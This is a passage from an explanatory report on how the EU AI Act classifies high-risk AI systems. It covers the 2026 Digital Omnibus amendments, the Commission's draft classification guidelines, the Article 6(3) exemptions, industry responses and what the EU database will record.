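|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| appliedAI, survey | 113 start-ups, by flagship product | The start-ups | 2022 draft | 33% | 15% |
| appliedAI, use-case library | 106 enterprise systems | appliedAI's reviewers | 2021 and 2022 drafts | 18% | 40% |
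| Hauer and colleagues | 535 German projects | Two computer scientists and a legal scholar | 2021 draft | 30% | 4% |
| appliedAI Institute for Europe, database | 641 systems, from the two studies above | The same reviewers | 2021 and 2022 drafts | 28% | 10% |
| Algemene Rekenkamer | 287 Dutch government systems | The government bodies | Final Act | 10% | 15% |
| *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* | 138 imagined uses | A language model and the researchers | AI Act, including Annex III | 58% | 0% |
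| appliedAI Institute for Europe, start-up study | 628 German start-ups, by riskiest use case | Five language models, then two reviewers | Final Act, without the Article 6(3) filter | 23% | 11% |

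## Have the final law and the guidelines settled the unclear cases?

Most of the doubts that appliedAI recorded in 2023 now have at least a provisional answer. The adopted Act settled some of the wording, and an amendment of July 2026 changed the definition of a safety component. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) explain how it interprets the rest. Under that interpretation, most private fraud detection is not high-risk, and neither are pure cybersecurity tools for power or water companies. AI in regulated products is still hard to classify.

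### The argument from legal uncertainty

The 40% unclear share became evidence for the argument that the Act's wording leaves it unclear whether many systems are high-risk, that cautious companies treat those systems as high-risk, and that the resulting costs deter investment. There is good evidence that the wording is unclear, much less on how companies respond, and very little on whether the costs deter investment.

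The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the adopted version of the Digital Omnibus on AI, acknowledges in its preamble that the Act's definition of a safety component, a central term, "does not provide the necessary clarity" and could make more systems high-risk than the risks justify.

Practitioners have the same trouble. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) studied 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 workers. The researchers built a web tool that turns the Act's rules into a series of questions, with definitions, examples, links to the law and an expert's contact details. Eleven employees used it to classify one of their own AI projects while the researchers watched. The other 67 used it alone while the tool logged their clicks.

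The observed users struggled with the terms "AI system" and "safety component", partly because EU machinery law defines the latter differently. They also found it hard to tell whether any of the 20 product laws in Annex I required a third-party assessment of their product. Some misread the questions about prohibited practices and considered how someone might misuse the system instead of what it was for. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 (31%) reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of them named the one about product laws. They opened the definitions and examples more than any other kind of help.

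Schnitzer and colleagues studied where people struggle, not how often they choose the right class. The 31% could understate the number of mistakes, because someone who applies the wrong definition may not notice. But the participants took part before the Commission had published any guidance on these terms.

It is much less certain that companies choose the high-risk class when in doubt. appliedAI's only evidence was suppliers' reports of reluctant customers. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) also warns providers that customers will not buy a system if they disagree with its classification. But the firm reports that many manufacturers had assumed their products were not high-risk when the law was open to either reading. The Dutch auditors had also warned of an incentive to choose the lower class. These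 are impressions, and nobody seems to have counted which choice is more common.

A company that wrongly treats its system as high-risk spends money on unnecessary compliance, especially if it has to set up quality management from scratch. The claim about investment rests mainly on opinions, such as those in the survey of 15 venture capital firms. Lawmakers wrote in the Omnibus that the compliance burden was heavier than expected, but they blamed late technical standards and slow national authorities.

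Defenders of broad wording reply that, with guidance to explain it, it protects people from uses that a list of specific products would miss. The European Commission makes this argument about AI that private firms use on behalf of public authorities, saying that the risk to people's rights is the same whether an authority or its contractor runs the system. Annex III is a closed list of uses, and the Commission needs a formal amendment to add one, but general wording within each use covers new products without an amendment. This defence depends on the guidance, and the Commission missed its legal deadline of 2 February 2026 for publishing it.

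### The five disputed terms

The table compares the main sources of doubt in 2023 with the law and the draft guidelines.

| Disputed term | Status | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and money-laundering detection | Settled for most private firms, if the final guidelines follow the draft | Annex III, points 5(b) and 6 |
| Cybersecurity tools | Settled for critical infrastructure, open for regulated products | Recital 55 |
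| Critical infrastructure | Narrowed | Article 3(62); Annex III, point 2 |
| Task allocation | Narrowed | Annex III, point 4(b) |
| Safety component | Narrowed, but open for many products | Articles 3(14), 6(1a) and 6(1b) |

**Fraud and money laundering.** appliedAI could not tell whether a bank that looks for money laundering is acting on behalf of the police. Under the draft, a private firm acts on an authority's behalf only if the authority has delegated work to it or asked for its help in specific cases. A firm that acts voluntarily, or because the law requires it to, acts for itself. The European Commission's example is an accounting firm that uses AI to detect money laundering.

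The same reasoning takes Danske Bank's software out of the high-risk class and the retailer A.S. Adventure's fraud detection out of the unclear group. If it also applies to the other 12 unclear law-enforcement cases, appliedAI's range falls from 18%–58% to 17%–44%. The Act separately exempts the detection of financial fraud from the rule on credit scoring. The rule on life and health insurance has no such exemption, as the compliance vendor Modulos points out.

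**Cybersecurity.** Recital 55 of the adopted Act keeps the exception the governments proposed in 2022, so a network-security tool like Aprio's is not a safety component of critical infrastructure. But the European Commission limits the exception to critical infrastructure. In a regulated product, a cybersecurity component can be a safety component if its failure could endanger people or property. This could matter for a connected medical device or a lift that an attacker could take over.

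**Critical infrastructure.** appliedAI had asked whether national or European definitions of critical infrastructure would apply. The Act now uses the definition in an EU directive on critical entities. The European Commission reads this to mean that a system is high-risk only if its user is an operator that a member state has formally identified as critical. This reduces the number of systems that qualify, but the same tool could still be high-risk in one country and not in another.

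Suppliers may also not know which of their customers are on a member state's list, because operators don't have to tell them. The Commission says suppliers can choose to meet the high-risk requirements anyway, or operators can demand this in contracts without saying why. This guidance gives suppliers a reason to treat doubtful systems as high-risk.

The AI must also directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm, and the Commission's examples are inconsistent. The Commission lists detecting worn parts as a safety function, yet excludes predictive maintenance for roads and gas pipelines from the high-risk class because other safeguards remain in place. It also excludes systems that only supply information, but counts a translation tool for transport staff and drivers as high-risk.

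**Task allocation.** The Act keeps the rule on AI that allocates tasks to workers, and the draft's general rules remove most of appliedAI's doubt about Swisscom's call routing. Human involvement does not change the system's purpose, even if the system only recommends the next step. Sending calls to the employees who handle them best also looks like profiling, which rules out the Article 6(3) filter. The main remaining question is whether skill with a type of call counts as a personal trait or a form of behaviour.

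### AI in regulated products

The Omnibus changed the definition of a safety component, a term that appliedAI, Hauer's reviewers and the practitioners had struggled with. Under the new Article 3(14), a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Article 6(1a) adds that AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency, performance and similar purposes is not a safety component. Under Article 6(1b), however, such AI still counts as one if its failure would endanger health and safety.

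The European Commission had already interpreted the old definition in much the same way, and its examples are still useful. AI that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance is meant to save energy, but it is a safety component if a fault could cause a fire or release carbon monoxide. AI that only adjusts the heating schedule is not a safety component, because a fault would at worst leave the house cold or raise the bill. A provider therefore has to analyse how its system can fail as well as what it is for.

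This makes some of the old cases easier to classify. The Commission counts detecting dangerous wear as a safety function, and accepts that software supplied as an add-on or remote service can be a safety component. The smartphone app that predicts when a lift needs repair is therefore probably high-risk if it looks for faults that could injure someone, but probably not if it only forecasts when the lift will be out of service.

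The amendment also makes it unclear whether AI that improves efficiency is a safety component if its failure could destroy goods without hurting anyone. Article 3(14) covers danger to property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety.

Even a safety component is high-risk only if the product requires a third-party conformity assessment, and the Commission interprets this condition broadly. Some product laws let manufacturers certify their own products, but only if they follow harmonised standards (technical standards officially recognised by the EU). Many companies had assumed that AI in such products was not high-risk. The Commission considers the condition met if the product is subject to "enhanced regulatory scrutiny", which includes having to follow such standards. Osborne Clarke concludes that substantially more systems may be high-risk than a straightforward reading of the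 Act suggests.

The Omnibus gives the Commission some support. The amended Article 43(3) sets out what manufacturers must do if they certify a product containing high-risk AI themselves, by following standards. That rule would be pointless if self-certification took the product out of the high-risk class. But Article 6(1c) does narrow the condition by excluding products that need outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

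The draft makes clear that only the AI Act's own definition of a safety component counts, which removes the confusion with machinery law. But practitioners must now also know which product laws make standards mandatory, in addition to which ones require an outside assessor.

### The Article 6(3) filter

A system that falls under Annex III is not high-risk if it meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by grade.
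- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a finished text.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review. One example is a check for inconsistencies in a teacher's grading.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as finding the legal provisions that a benefits officer will need.

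A system that meets one of these conditions is still high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, health or likely behaviour. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. A tool that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions could meet the condition on patterns, but it loses the exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

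The European Commission argues that the conditions are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights, so companies and authorities must interpret them narrowly. A system does not qualify for an exception if it labels documents as more or less useful, or recommends a decision in a particular case. Adding a person who approves the output is not enough to take a system out of the high-risk class. If several AI systems jointly influence a decision, the Commission treats them as one system. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that this principle also applies to AI agents that work together.

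Osborne Clarke expects the filter to be narrower than many providers had hoped, because AI for recruitment, credit assessment, migration and law enforcement usually involves some profiling. If so, applying the filter would probably lower the high-risk share in the 2026 start-up study only a little.

Providers decide for themselves whether the filter exempts their system. They must document their assessment before putting the system on the market, show it to national authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. The filter removes most of the cost of being high-risk, but providers still have to classify their systems.

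### The response to the draft

The Commission accepted comments on the draft until 23 July 2026. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents companies that sell software to other businesses, submitted *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026). It asked the Commission to state that standard cybersecurity products, such as threat detection and identity management, are not high-risk. BSA argued that the burden of a high-risk classification would discourage good security. The concern is fair for general office software, but weaker where a security failure could make a machine or medical device dangerous.

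BSA also wanted to exclude AI that cannot act directly on the system it analyses and whose output a person reviews. This would go too far because it would exempt software that monitors for dangerous wear and alerts a technician, even though people could be hurt if the software misses a fault.

Its main objection concerned general-purpose systems, which customers can use for many tasks. Under the draft, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising promotes them. (This also answers appliedAI's question about whether a supplier can keep a tool out of the high-risk class by restricting who may use it: it can, if all its materials are consistent.)

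BSA wrote that these paragraphs would "effectively eliminate" the category of general-purpose systems, and that a customer who chooses a high-risk use should be responsible for it. The Act already treats a customer as the provider if the customer changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one. BSA's request for examples of an adequate exclusion is also reasonable, since the European Commission gives none in its section on intended purpose. But BSA would also exempt any system whose provider clearly states that it did not design the system for particular high-risk uses. A provider could then sell a system to recruiters, knowing how they would use it, and have no high-risk duties.

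According to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. The final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow it.

### What the Omnibus delayed and what it changed

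The missing guidance helped delay the law itself. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the Commission's lateness played a key role in speeding up the Omnibus. More than 110 European companies were among those lobbying for a two-year pause. Lawmakers also cited the lack of technical standards and national authorities. By October 2026 only one of those standards, on quality management, had appeared, according to Tristan Marcelin of the European Parliament's research service.

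The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems were due to start. It postponed those duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

Postponing the duties does not change which systems are high-risk. The European Parliament and Council left the uses in Annex III and the conditions of the filter as they were. They changed classification only for products, through the new wording on safety components and outside assessment. They also moved machinery to the section of Annex I that covers cars and trains, where most of the Act's duties do not apply directly. AI in machinery can still be high-risk, but its requirements will come from machinery law, which the Commission must update by August 2028.

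The delay does have a lasting effect, because the Act's high-risk duties apply to systems already on the market when the duties start only if their design later changes significantly. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 will therefore count as high-risk but be exempt from those duties unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

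### What the EU database will count

The EU database will provide official figures on Annex III systems, but not a percentage comparable to the Commission's 5% to 15%. Article 49 requires providers to register most high-risk systems under Annex III and those they have exempted through the filter, so researchers will be able to see how often providers use the filter. But providers do not have to register ordinary low-risk systems, so the database will not give the total number of AI systems needed to calculate the high-risk share.

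The count of high-risk systems will also be incomplete. It will not include AI that is high-risk only because of Annex I, and such systems made up most of the high-risk ones in Hauer's sample. Critical-infrastructure systems go into national registers, and those for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a non-public section. Older systems that keep the same design will be missing too.

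The database will be least informative about the unclear cases. A provider that decides its system falls outside Annex III does not have to register it, even if that decision is wrong. For systems exempted through the filter, the Omnibus no longer requires providers to include a short summary of their reasons in the entry. National authorities can still request the full assessment, but the public will see only which condition the provider relied on.
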